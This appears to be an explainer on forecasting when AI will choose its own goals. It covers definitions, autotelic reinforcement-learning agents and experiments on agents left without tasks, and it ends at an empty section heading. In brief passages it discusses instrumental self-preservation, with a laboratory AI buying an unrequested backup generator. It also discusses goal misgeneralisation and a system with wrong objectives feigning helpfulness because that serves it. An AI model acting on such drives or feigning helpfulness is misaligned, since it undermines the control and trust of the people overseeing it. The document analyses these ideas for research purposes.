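# Forecasting when AI will set its own goals, given how little research there is

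## What would count as an AI that sets its own goals?

A goal-setting AI is a system that chooses which goals to pursue, not only how to pursue the goals it is given. Most AI systems in use today start work only when a person makes a request, such as typing a question into a chatbot or giving a bug to a coding agent (a language model that can run programs and use other software). *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes most current systems as reactive in this way. It treats forming an objective as a capability gap separate from planning and from maintaining a goal over time.

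Forecasting when AI will set its own goals requires a definition that would lead two observers to the same answer about the same machine. The phrase "setting a goal" is too broad, because it covers everything from picking which drawer to open first to deciding what one's life is for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful starting point. It defines a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, and separates whatever sets the goal from whatever achieves it. A thermostat that keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C achieves a goal but doesn't set it, because a person chose the temperature.

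### Subgoals, tasks and purposes

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a chemistry laboratory, with robots, a budget and an account with the suppliers.

The company might ask for a cheaper catalyst for making ammonia, and the AI might then decide to screen iron compounds before nickel ones, order reagents and have a leaking reactor repaired. This is subgoal choice, which means choosing intermediate aims that serve a goal someone else supplied. AIs already do this routinely. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes in a 2026 post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that coding agents can start other agents and write instructions for them.

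The company might instead say only "do useful chemistry", or give no instruction and rely on a drive that the designers built in, such as curiosity. The AI then has to choose ammonia over batteries or dyes. This is task choice, in which an AI chooses its own tasks under a broad mandate or a built-in drive. Researchers who build autotelic agents, which generate their own goals and learning signals, work mainly on this ability.

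Purpose choice goes further, because the AI adopts or revises the ultimate aims that its chosen tasks serve. The laboratory AI would show purpose choice if it stopped treating useful chemistry as its ultimate aim, started to value the health of the river downstream for its own sake, and chose its experiments accordingly.

Engineers make a similar distinction. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines an agent's mission as what it is supposed to achieve, and its goals can change while the mission stays the same. A laboratory that switches from working on ammonia to batteries changes its goals within the same mission, so it has made a task choice without changing its purpose.

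The line between subgoals and tasks is blurry. Every project under the mandate "do useful chemistry" serves that mandate, so all task choice could be called subgoal choice. The two differ in how much the mandate leaves open. Chin and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who sets out to prove a theorem without knowing which theorem it will be. Someone who asks an AI for a cheaper ammonia catalyst can recognise one when the AI produces it, but if they ask for useful chemistry, they have to judge afterwards whether the project it chose was worth doing.

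An AI also hasn't set its own goal if another AI assigned it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. If a second AI gives the laboratory AI its ammonia project, the second AI is the user, and the question becomes where the second AI got the idea.

Pursuing a subgoal can look like choosing a purpose. Suppose the laboratory AI buys a backup generator that nobody asked for. A well-known argument in AI safety holds that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains the pattern through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. An end can come about only if certain conditions hold, so a system that pursues the end for long enough will tend to secure those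 conditions. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation connect. Whoever is right about how often this will happen, buying a generator to keep the ammonia project running is a subgoal.

Goals that an AI acquires by accident in training can also be mistaken for goals it set itself. Fourie describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. A laboratory AI that learned to pursue striking graphs instead of sound chemistry would not have chosen that goal.

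A definition of an AI that sets its own goals shouldn't require those goals to be free of all outside influence. That would exclude every possible machine, and probably every person as well, since nobody picks their genes or upbringing. The practical question is how much the AI chooses within the limits of its design and instructions. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes a small language model given file tools, a long-term memory and an instruction to propose its own task whenever the user supplied none. The model could also refine or reject a task the user did supply. The paper notes that such an agent's goals still always stay within the bounds of its implementation and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), even if the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". In the paper's trials, the agent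 did not explore its files unless the system prompt encouraged it to.

### Breadth, persistence and competence

Nachkov and colleagues' agent chose its own tasks. Over repeated unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for identifying perfect and square numbers, and it solved these problems very well. If choosing tasks were enough, AI had reached the milestone by 2025. But people who worry about or hope for goal-setting AI don't have such programs in mind, so the definition must also address the setting, duration and quality of the choice.

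The real world differs from a toy one in breadth. A simulated laboratory returns a yield for every experiment, while work in a real one can be disrupted by late reagents or a technician's resignation. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work). According to the article, the best attempts to measure this gap are still odd experiments: vending-machine simulators, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

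Persistence means keeping a goal through interruptions until it is finished, revised or out of date. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) defines it similarly and adds that language models rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt at every turn. That describes a plain chatbot better than the coding agents of 2026, which run for long stretches and leave notes for one another. Notes don't always preserve a goal, though. Nachkov and colleagues' agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, then chose the same task again on the next run. It also followed a user's advice about novelty for only one run, because it had not saved the advice.

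Competence includes both choosing something worth doing and doing it, and an AI can be better at one than the other. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes trying both kinds of work with an elaborate set-up of cooperating agents. On large software projects whose results were easy to check, the agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to investigate. This is the contrast one would expect if AIs are becoming able to carry out goals sooner than they are able to choose them. But the evidence is suggestive at most, because these are one person's estimates on a handful of projects, and people had already heavily optimised the research problem.

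Together, these requirements define the working milestone as an AI that, given no task or only a broad mandate, chooses worthwhile goals in the real world and pursues them competently for weeks.

The milestone requires an AI to choose its own tasks, but not its own purpose. A laboratory AI told to "do useful chemistry" would qualify if it picked a problem that chemists agreed was worth picking and worked on it sensibly for six weeks, even if it never considered whether chemistry matters. "Worthwhile" is vague, but a panel of chemists could make it more precise by rating the AI's projects alongside human ones without knowing which were which. The threshold of "weeks" is somewhat arbitrary and is meant to exclude brief successes that could be due to luck.

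The milestone also depends on somebody leaving an AI without an assignment. A system might be able to set its own goals for a year before anyone tries this. Cotra faces the same issue with "self-sufficient AI", a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. In Planned Obsolescence, she counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects AI companies to automate their own supply chain as soon as they can. It is less clear who would profit from leaving an AI without an assignment, so the delay between ability and demonstration could be longer for goal-setting AI.

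### Whether a machine has goals at all

Some critics say that machines have no goals to set. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" covers two different things. In his account, the goals of evolved creatures are bundles of drives that persist across situations and come with a sense of self and an urge to survive, while the "goals" of software are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. He writes that a language model left alone will sit there forever.

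His test is whether anything is at stake in the deception, which does not require consciousness. A moth with a deceptive wing pattern has no idea what it is doing, but the genes behind the pattern become more or less common depending on whether the deception works. Nothing comparable depends on whether a deployed chatbot deceives its user. Fourie reaches a similar position from Aristotle, arguing that AI systems are like a bed, which is for sleeping only because people make and use it that way, rather than an oak, which grows by its own nature.

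On the rival view, whether an AI sets its own goals depends on its behaviour. Chin and colleagues count anything that can set goals as a goal-setter, whatever it is made of. People say that a corporation wants profit without supposing that it feels anything, and Chin and colleagues would describe an AI in the same terms if its behaviour were sufficiently goal-directed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended such language against a similar critic by calling it "useful and predictive".

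Boudry is right to warn against assuming that ambition comes automatically with intelligence. His distinction also matters for purpose choice, because an AI whose deepest commitments change with each new prompt has not adopted a purpose in any interesting sense. His image of a model that sits idle until prompted is less convincing. A few lines of code can prompt the model every minute, and if it then picks its own projects, it raises the practical questions whether or not it has an inner life. Explaining how evolution produced stable drives also does not show that training can never produce them. Boudry himself allows that natural selection among AI systems in the wild might eventually do so.

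Judging an AI's goals by its behaviour is difficult because the same behaviour can serve different aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong objectives may look helpful because looking helpful is useful to it. One response is to examine the system's internal workings. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for internal representations. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained a second program to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The second program misjudged only 1.7% of squares. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for stable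 dispositions, which any real goal would require, inconclusive.

Behaviour is the better guide to when such an AI has arrived, and the working milestone relies on it. Observers could hardly be wrong about whether the laboratory AI spent six weeks on ammonia, though they could misread why. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser likewise advised forecasting what machines can do rather than how they do it, in a 2016 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought abilities were easier to predict over the long term than designs because the economic incentives are tied to abilities.

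### How the definition moves the date

A careful forecast of when an event will happen gives a probability for each year in which it might happen, and a probability that it never will. This is called a probability distribution, and its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An operationalisation is a definition of the event precise enough for observers to agree on whether it has happened.

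Muehlhauser's review shows how to make a definition measurable. He started with "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human jobs about as well as a typical person. He then specified that it must be able to do 95% of the occupations on a US government list at the level of a median worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He also varied these numbers, since someone who cares about employment might prefer 70% of occupations at human cost. Employers wouldn't replace workers with machines that cost 10,000 times as much. AI would meet each version of the definition at a different date, and he complained that forecasters rarely made clear in their published forecasts which version they meant.

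Such choices of definition matter most when the event looks close. Cotra observes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". Adding three years barely changes a forecast of fifty years but more than doubles a forecast of two. Cotra guesses that AI research will reach "adequacy", where AI could make at least some progress with no humans involved, within a couple of years. "Parity", where losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, might take a couple of years more, and "supremacy", where research would go faster without the people, another year after that. By these guesses, "AI that does AI research" is about two years away or about five, depending on which of the three a speaker means.

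Some changes of wording have less effect. The Redwood Research author gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26% for a stricter version in which firing every human would slow the work by only about 5%. Widening the domain changed the forecast much more. The same author's median was early 2031 for parity in AI research, and late 2034 for parity across the whole industrial base behind AI, plus the ability to win wars. Counted from the spring of 2026, the wait grows from about five years to between eight and nine.

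Subtracting one event's median date from another's can misstate the expected wait between them. The author's medians for parity in AI research and for AI that outperforms top experts at remote work are about 3.5 years apart, yet the author's median for the wait between the two events is about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. Each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances accumulate in the forecast for the later date. Forecasting goal-setting AI by adding up stages, such as from choosing subgoals to choosing tasks to working unsupervised for weeks, has the same problem.

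People can share a precise definition and still disagree. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate self-sufficient AI using a shared definition. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They disagree about robots, tacit knowledge and profit incentives. But two people who argue over whether AI will "set its own goals" by 2030 may not disagree about any facts, if one is thinking of a program that picks its next coding exercise and the other of an AI that runs a laboratory and decides the purpose of its chemistry research.

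## How do researchers build agents that generate goals, and how much of this research is there?

Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have been trying to build machines that choose what to learn. Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to take the actions that earn it a numerical reward. Normally an engineer writes the rule that determines the reward, such as a point for each win at chess, and that rule sets the goal. An agent that generates its own goals needs an internal source of reward.

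### From curiosity to self-set goals

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea back to papers that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote in 1991. In one version of his proposal, an agent earns reward when its predictions about the world turn out wrong, and in another, when they improve. A robot rewarded for errors could stand in front of a television showing static for ever, because it will never predict the next frame. If it were rewarded for improvement instead, it would get no reward from the static and would have to look elsewhere.

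An agent with this kind of curiosity is rewarded for what it learns, but it has no goal of bringing about a particular state of the world. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested instead rewarding progress in competence, meaning progress at achieving goals the agent has set itself. Oudeyer works in developmental robotics, where researchers build robots that learn much as children do, to study how children learn. Roboticists in this tradition got physical robots to teach themselves to move around, handle soft objects and use one tool to operate another. According to *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), robots could learn skills such as tool use in a few dozen hours.

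The learning methods in those robots struggled with raw camera images and often generalised poorly to new situations. Deep reinforcement learning, which stores behaviour in a large neural network, handles both problems better. The survey by Colas and colleagues brought the two traditions together under the name "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". It first appeared in 2020, with a journal version in 2022. The systems it catalogues predate the use of large language models in this work, but newer agents still use much the same loop.

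### The loop inside an autotelic agent

Imagine a robot arm at a laboratory bench, with some glass vials in reach and no instructions.

The arm needs a goal in a form it can use. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, usually a list of numbers, and $R_g$ is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. For "put the vial in the middle of the rack", $z_g$ could be the coordinates of the middle of the rack, and $R_g$ could return 1 when the vial is within a centimetre of that point and 0 otherwise. A goal in this form can also be an image that the camera view should match, a sentence that is true or false of the scene, or a set of weights on competing objectives.

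The agent then samples a goal from those it can describe. It can do this at random, but most designs favour some goals over others.

The arm then acts using its policy, the learned rule that turns what it senses into its next movement. The policy also takes the goal as an input, so the same network can aim for the rack in one attempt and the sink in another. The arm stores a record of each attempt.

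After the attempt, the agent rewards itself by applying $R_g$ to the record. If the vial landed in the sink, the attempt scores 0 for the rack. Many agents then rescore the same attempt with the sink as the target, which makes it a success. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. It lets the arm learn how to reach the sink from a failed attempt to reach the rack, and it greatly reduces the number of attempts the arm needs.

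Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the policy network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In the fuller designs, the agent also revises how it describes goals, which descriptions it treats as valid goals, how it scores them and which it prefers, before the loop starts again.

Agents differ in how much of this loop they control. In 12 of the 27 systems the survey catalogues, engineers wrote both the goal descriptions and the scoring rules in advance, and the agent only picked among them. Another nine learned their own descriptions, mostly of images, but used a ready-made scoring rule. Only six learned both, and none of the 27 chooses a purpose. The term "generating goals" therefore overstates what happens in much of this work. An agent that picks target coordinates within limits an engineer set does choose its own tasks, but the engineer has already made most of the interesting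 decisions.

### Learning progress

Picking goals at random wastes a lot of time. Gaven and colleagues built a small text world, Little-Zoo, in which an agent picks up objects, grows plants with water and uses the plants to raise animals. Each goal pairs an instruction with a set of available objects. In the experiments, 80% of the goals were impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water for the plants, and only 0.1% involved the hardest feasible task, raising a carnivore.

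A common remedy is to practise where practice is paying off. Let $C_t(g)$ be the chance that the agent achieves goal $g$ after $t$ rounds of training. Ideally the agent would know how much another $k$ rounds would help, which is $C_{t+k}(g) - C_t(g)$. It can't see the future, so it uses the recent past as a stand-in:

$$LP_t(g) = C_t(g) - C_{t-k}(g)$$

Learning progress is the recent change in an agent's success at a goal. Many systems use only the size of this change, so the agent also practices goals at which it is getting worse.

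Suppose the arm has three goals.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Size of change | Chance that the arm practises it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncap a vial | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 7% |
| Pour 10 ml without spilling | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 87% |
| Lift the bolted-down bench | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 7% |

The last column follows the rule that Gaven and colleagues use. Some of the time the agent picks a goal uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks in proportion to the size of the change. The random share falls from 100% to 20% during training. At 20%, pouring gets 0.8 plus a third of 0.2, or about 87%, and the other two goals get about 7% each. The random picks are useful because the arm has no information about the bolts in the bench, and a goal that is impossible today may become possible once the arm has learned something else.

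Now suppose that pouring levels off at 90%, while uncapping slips from 95% to 80% because the arm has neglected it. Uncapping has changed by 15 points and pouring hasn't changed, so the arm goes back to uncapping. One system in the survey also multiplies the change by the failure rate, so if two goals are changing equally fast, the agent practises the one it is worse at.

Some researchers have used a simpler rule and picked goals of medium difficulty. This rule can select goals that depend only on chance. An agent that tries to make a fair coin land heads will keep succeeding about half the time, which looks like ideal difficulty, although there is nothing to learn. Chance can also distort measured learning progress. If the agent gets four heads in ten tosses and later gets six in ten, the improvement is luck, but it looks just like the arm's progress at pouring. A reliable estimate of progress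 takes many attempts at each goal, and an agent with thousands of goals can't make that many.

### What language models changed

A sentence can express goals that are awkward to write as coordinates, such as "sort the vials by size", and people can read it. The survey describes an early system, IMAGINE, that set goals outside its own experience by finding templates in the goal sentences it had met and recombining them. In the same way, an arm that knows "lift the red vial" and "shake the blue flask" could set itself the goal "lift the blue flask". Most of the other systems could only aim for outcomes similar to ones they had already encountered.

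With a large language model, an agent can use its results on one goal to estimate its success at similar goals, which helps when it has too few attempts to test each one. Gaven and colleagues trained a small language model as an agent in Little-Zoo and trained a second copy, called MAGELLAN, to predict the agent's success at any goal written in words. When the agent gets better at growing one plant, the predictions for similar plants also rise without separate tests. The agent practised on 25,000 goals over 500,000 attempts. MAGELLAN was the only method that got it to 90% success in every category without a human expert grouping the goals beforehand. A rival method that used the expert's groups learned faster, largely because the expert had put all the impossible goals in one group, where the agent could easily avoid them.

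Work in 2026 has tried to improve the signal used to choose goals. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring how much an agent's success at a goal changes after it has had a chance to adapt, rather than its immediate performance, but leaves testing this to future work. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) point out that a signal such as learning progress misses much of what makes a goal worth practising. For example, learning to make a pickaxe may matter mostly because of the ten other goals it makes possible. Their method uses a language model to estimate how much each goal would help with later ones and whether practising it now is likely to work, then combines these estimates with measured learning progress. They tested it on 256 written goals in Craftax, a survival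 game in the style of Minecraft. When the aim was to do well across all the goals, the benefit ranged from slightly faster learning to larger gains that lasted until the end of training, depending on how each learner carried skills from one task to another.

This is closer to having a reason for choosing a goal, but the reason is that the goal helps with other goals on a list the researchers supplied.

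### What still fails

An agent can use learning progress to find out what it can learn, but not whether it is worth learning. The arm could keep getting better at stacking vials into taller and taller towers and never do anything a chemist would want.

Some designers ask a language model which problems are interesting, on the theory that it has absorbed human taste from human writing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose goals as people do. The test was a game with six potions, each with an unknown recipe of two or four ingredients, and some recipes shared hidden parts. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose a potion, tried a recipe and found out whether it worked. Players then took a surprise test on the recipes. The 175 human players got no extra money or course credit for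 learning.

People tended to learn the potions one by one and then rehearse them in cycles. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B mostly found a potion they could make and kept making it. Their success rates were higher than people's during the game but fell sharply in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, although it improved a lot when the researchers turned the potions into acrobatic moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern and scored almost perfectly when tested on the six potions. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their scores during the game and somewhat reduced the drop in the test for GPT-5 and Qwen3, but it did little to make the models' choice of goals more human.

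The models are from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, so the exact scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. However, Molinaro and colleagues got similar results from the newer GPT-5.4 when it played the game on screen. The game also offered a fixed menu, so it tested how models choose goals, not whether they can invent them. The researchers also note that matching people isn't always desirable. Nobody had told the players that the point was to learn every recipe, so a model that kept repeating a success hadn't misread its instructions. But it showed little sign of learning for its own sake, the drive that autotelic designs deliberately add. This is a reason not to assume that a language model already has that drive.

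Keeping an agent's goals novel is a separate problem, even when the goals are sentences and there is no limit to the sentences it could write. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left coding agents on a simulated island without an assigned task. One agent spent roughly the second half of its thirty hours on the same kind of activity, laying out a different pattern on the ground each hour. The island held only twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, so it is hard to tell whether the repetition came from the agent's limitations or from the lack of things to do there.

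Almost all of this research happens in small simulated worlds. Little-Zoo offers eight actions and shows the agent everything in the scene, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their findings to open-ended learning in the real world. Colas and colleagues note that the methods they reviewed can only handle goals whose completion shows in a single snapshot of the world. Even "jump twice" requires some record of what happened before, and "run a sound six-week study of ammonia catalysts" is far harder. Coding agents already keep notes, so memory may now be the easier part of the problem, but writing an $R_g$ for "sound" or "worthwhile" is still hard.

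Choosing goals is harder when some of them require cooperation. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) put two agents in a world where some goals needed both of them. Agents that picked their goals independently seldom picked the same shared goal at the same time, and they never mastered the full range of goals. Letting one agent send the other a message before each attempt fixed this in a simple navigation task. An agent in a real laboratory would have the same problem with many more parties, most of them people with their own plans.

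Researchers also have trouble measuring progress in this field. They can score an agent on a task they give it. For an agent that invents its own tasks, Colas and colleagues list indirect measures, such as how much of the world it explores or how quickly it later learns a task that people set. They concede that people will also have to judge whether what the agent does is interesting. Forecasters therefore have no single score to plot from 1991 to the present.

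### How much of this research is there?

The claim that few people work on goal-generating agents is plausible but hard to check. There is no known reliable count of the papers, research groups or funding, and no known equivalent for research on task-following agents, which would be needed to judge whether the field is comparatively small.

Researchers in automated planning use the term "goal reasoning" for agents that formulate and revise their own goals as circumstances change. The only published count at hand comes from ScienceGate, an index of academic papers, whose *goal reasoning* topic page lists 21 documents, two of them from the most recent five years it covers. The index is probably missing a good deal, because goal reasoning has had several workshops of its own as well as survey papers. Colas and colleagues catalogue 27 systems, but they picked them to illustrate a framework rather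 than to count all the research.

Workshops on intrinsically motivated open-ended learning (IMOL), where people who work on autotelic agents gather, give a rough idea of the field's size. The page for the *7th International Workshop on Intrinsically Motivated Open-ended Learning* (2025) lists ten speakers, eight of whom work at universities, including one who is also at DeepMind. The IMOL Workshop's *Intrinsically Motivated Open-ended Learning* calls the field "growing", but it is a workshop proposal and so has a reason to describe the field that way. The abstract for NeurIPS's *Intrinsically Motivated Open-ended Learning (IMOL)*, a one-day event at a major machine-learning conference in December 2024, says that artificial agents still lack people's flexibility in generating goals.

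The same names also keep coming up. Cédric Colas co-wrote both the survey and the MAGELLAN paper, and organised the 2024 workshop with Gaia Molinaro and others. Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the Craftax study, spoke at the 2025 workshop. This overlap could mean that the field is small, but someone who found the papers by following citations could also see it in one part of a large field.

A keyword search would miss some of this research, because much of it never uses the word "autotelic" and some of it doesn't mention goals. At the start of each game, the game-playing system Agent57 picked how much weight to give curiosity and how much to give the score. Its creators described this as a way of shaping rewards, but Colas and colleagues count it as an agent choosing a goal. They say much the same about research on "empowerment", which trains agents to develop skills that lead to clearly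 different outcomes and rarely discusses goals.

Searching for other labels would return too many irrelevant papers. "Intrinsic motivation" includes agents that get a bonus for curiosity while working on a task somebody else set, and Colas and colleagues leave these out because such agents don't represent goals. "Open-endedness" includes simulated evolution, where new forms keep appearing but no individual agent chooses anything. The total could easily change several times over depending on the search terms. It would be better to take a random sample of papers on AI agents from the main conferences and have two readers sort them by whether the agent or the experimenter picks the goal. That would give the share of papers in which the agent picks the goal, with a margin of error, and would also allow the comparison with task-following research.

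The claim has some indirect support. Molinaro and colleagues write that most tests of language models, and most psychology experiments on people, measure performance on a goal that the experimenter imposed. They know the literature, and their judgement fits how benchmarks usually work. But they also have an interest in emphasizing this gap, because they present their paper as filling it.

Funding is even harder to trace. The MAGELLAN paper acknowledges support from the European Commission's Horizon Europe programme and the French Defence Innovation Agency. The US National Science Foundation partly supported two of the potion study's researchers, and others worked at Amazon's AGI Lab. These details show that public funders, a defence agency and a large company all take some interest, but they don't include the amounts needed to work out a budget for the field.

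Companies also do work that they don't publish. A company whose agents invented their own training problems would have good commercial reasons to keep this secret, and it might think of the work as producing training data rather than as research on goals. We can't tell from public records whether there is one such team or fifty. Any unpublished work makes the field larger than it looks, but not necessarily a larger share of AI research, because companies also keep much of their work on task-following agents secret.

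"Thin" is therefore a fair guess for the published work on goal generation as a share of research on agents, though nobody should put a number on it. Papers on curiosity and self-set goals span thirty-five years and use half a dozen names for the subject, so the literature as a whole is more scattered than thin. "Thin" fits better for work closer to the working milestone, which hardly any of the papers address. What that implies for dates is a separate question.

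## What do today's AI agents do when nobody gives them a task?

Since 2025, researchers have run a handful of experiments to find out what language-model agents do when nobody gives them a task. The researchers have to send a message to start the agent, and often another whenever it stops. These messages don't name a task, but their wording can still push the agent towards particular activities.

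### What agents do with free time

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In each cycle, it could store and look up memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It ended each cycle by writing a note to itself, which started the next cycle. The prompt included the sentence, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

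In seven of the 18 runs, the agents took on projects. One o3 agent began with ant colonies and came up with a "negative pheromone" that would steer ant-inspired search programs away from bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a test program it couldn't run, and found four bugs by tracing the code step by step. In four other runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One Gemini agent, for example, incorrectly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle. In the remaining seven runs, the agents mostly did philosophy. One Opus agent applied to its own identity the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after all its planks are replaced.

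GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all three of their runs each, and Opus philosophised in all three of its own. This consistency is weak evidence because the three runs of each model were far from independent. All six models ran at or near temperature 0, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most likely next word. But Grok also ran at temperature 0, and its three runs fell into three different groups.

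The set-up also left the agents little to do except think and write. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to be proactive about choosing what to explore. The operator also had an influence. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said it was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it, and the agent then picked "emergence" as its first topic. Szeider himself thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for all three patterns.

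Nachkov and colleagues required their model, Qwen3-4B, to write down a task before it did anything else. Their experiment shows which tasks the model writes when told to write one, but not whether it would look for a task unprompted. The model's tasks included calculators and palindrome checkers, which the researchers note are common exercises in training data. They suspect that the model was never trained to generate tasks. They described its behavior but didn't quantify it or run a comparison group.

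### Choosing a goal or continuing a pattern?

A language model learns by predicting how text continues. A machine that wakes up with no task and wonders what it is would fit in a lot of science fiction, so an agent that philosophises after a prompt that gives it no task may only be continuing a familiar kind of story.

To judge whether an agent chose a goal, it is more useful to look at what the activity depends on than at where the idea came from. People who take up chess got the idea from somebody else, but they still chose to play. A chosen goal should persist when the prompt is reworded, but change when the agent learns something relevant to it. Experimenters can vary the prompt, the agent's history and its surroundings separately, and see which of them change the activity.

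Szeider varied the history for a different purpose. After the tenth cycle, he had each of the six models continue all 18 histories and rate its own experience from 1 (none at all) to 10 (fully human). Grok 4 gave itself an average of 1 when it continued its own runs and 9.3 when it continued Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5 never averaged more than 3.7, whichever history it continued. So Grok's self-ratings depended largely on the history it was given, and GPT-5's much less so. These ratings aren't evidence about experience, but an experimenter could use the same swap to study goals, by giving one model another's half-finished project and a reason to drop it, then seeing whether it carries on.

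*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a related test in which researchers took 400 decision points from recorded runs in three simulated environments, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the rest of the history in place. The agents often kept acting, and some did so even after noting that the task was missing. They were following a course set by a task someone else had given them, though anyone who saw only those actions might think they had goals of their own.

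In their main experiment, Cloos and colleagues ran 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of the simulated island for thirty hours each. A file described the agents as curious and easily bored. Whenever an agent stopped, the program sent it the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The agents built towers, climbed hills, bowled with the rock and threw cubes through the ring like basketballs. To find out how much of this came from the persona in the file, the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

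That is evidence against the simplest version of the pattern explanation, in which an agent told to be curious acts out curiosity. But there were only five runs, and the agents still received messages telling them to continue and memory files with instructions to record useful techniques. Changing the model made a bigger difference than removing the persona. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, all with the full persona, took up far fewer activities, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or tidying their notes.

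The agents borrowed bowling and basketball from people. Their discoveries about the island are harder to explain as borrowing, because the island did not exist when the models were trained. Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the simulator's designers did not know. Ordinary physics might suggest the idea, but one agent also tested the prediction that throwing a block while falling would shorten its flight, and found that it did.

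To test whether any of this was useful, the researchers gave the 13 experienced agents four goals that nobody had mentioned before, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 fresh agents whose memory files were empty. One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island starts with enough blocks for two, and an agent can build more only if it knows or finds out that throwing the rock hard creates extra blocks. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the fresh agents. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh agents, but they had no advantage at building a single tall tower.

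To check that the notes were the cause, the researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's memory. Its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three goals did not change. False notes also affected behavior. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never stood on a raised platform in thirty hours.

This is good evidence that agents can learn from activities nobody assigned. It is weaker evidence that choosing their own activities helped them, because they were compared only with agents that had no experience. To test this, a third group could spend thirty hours on randomly assigned activities. If those agents learned just as much, the benefit would come from time on the island rather than from choosing what to do there.

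In one episode, an agent seemed to hold itself to a goal. It celebrated a run of fifty juggling catches, later worked out that the catches had come too quickly to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under a stricter rule. A sceptic could answer that the agent may have been imitating the many scrupulous record-keepers in its training text.

The agents needed outside help to keep working. In trials without a reset, Cloos and colleagues found that agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The program therefore restarted each agent every hour, so the thirty hours consisted of thirty short sessions linked by notes. This is far short of the weeks of competent work in the working milestone.

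### Agents with unfinished work in front of them

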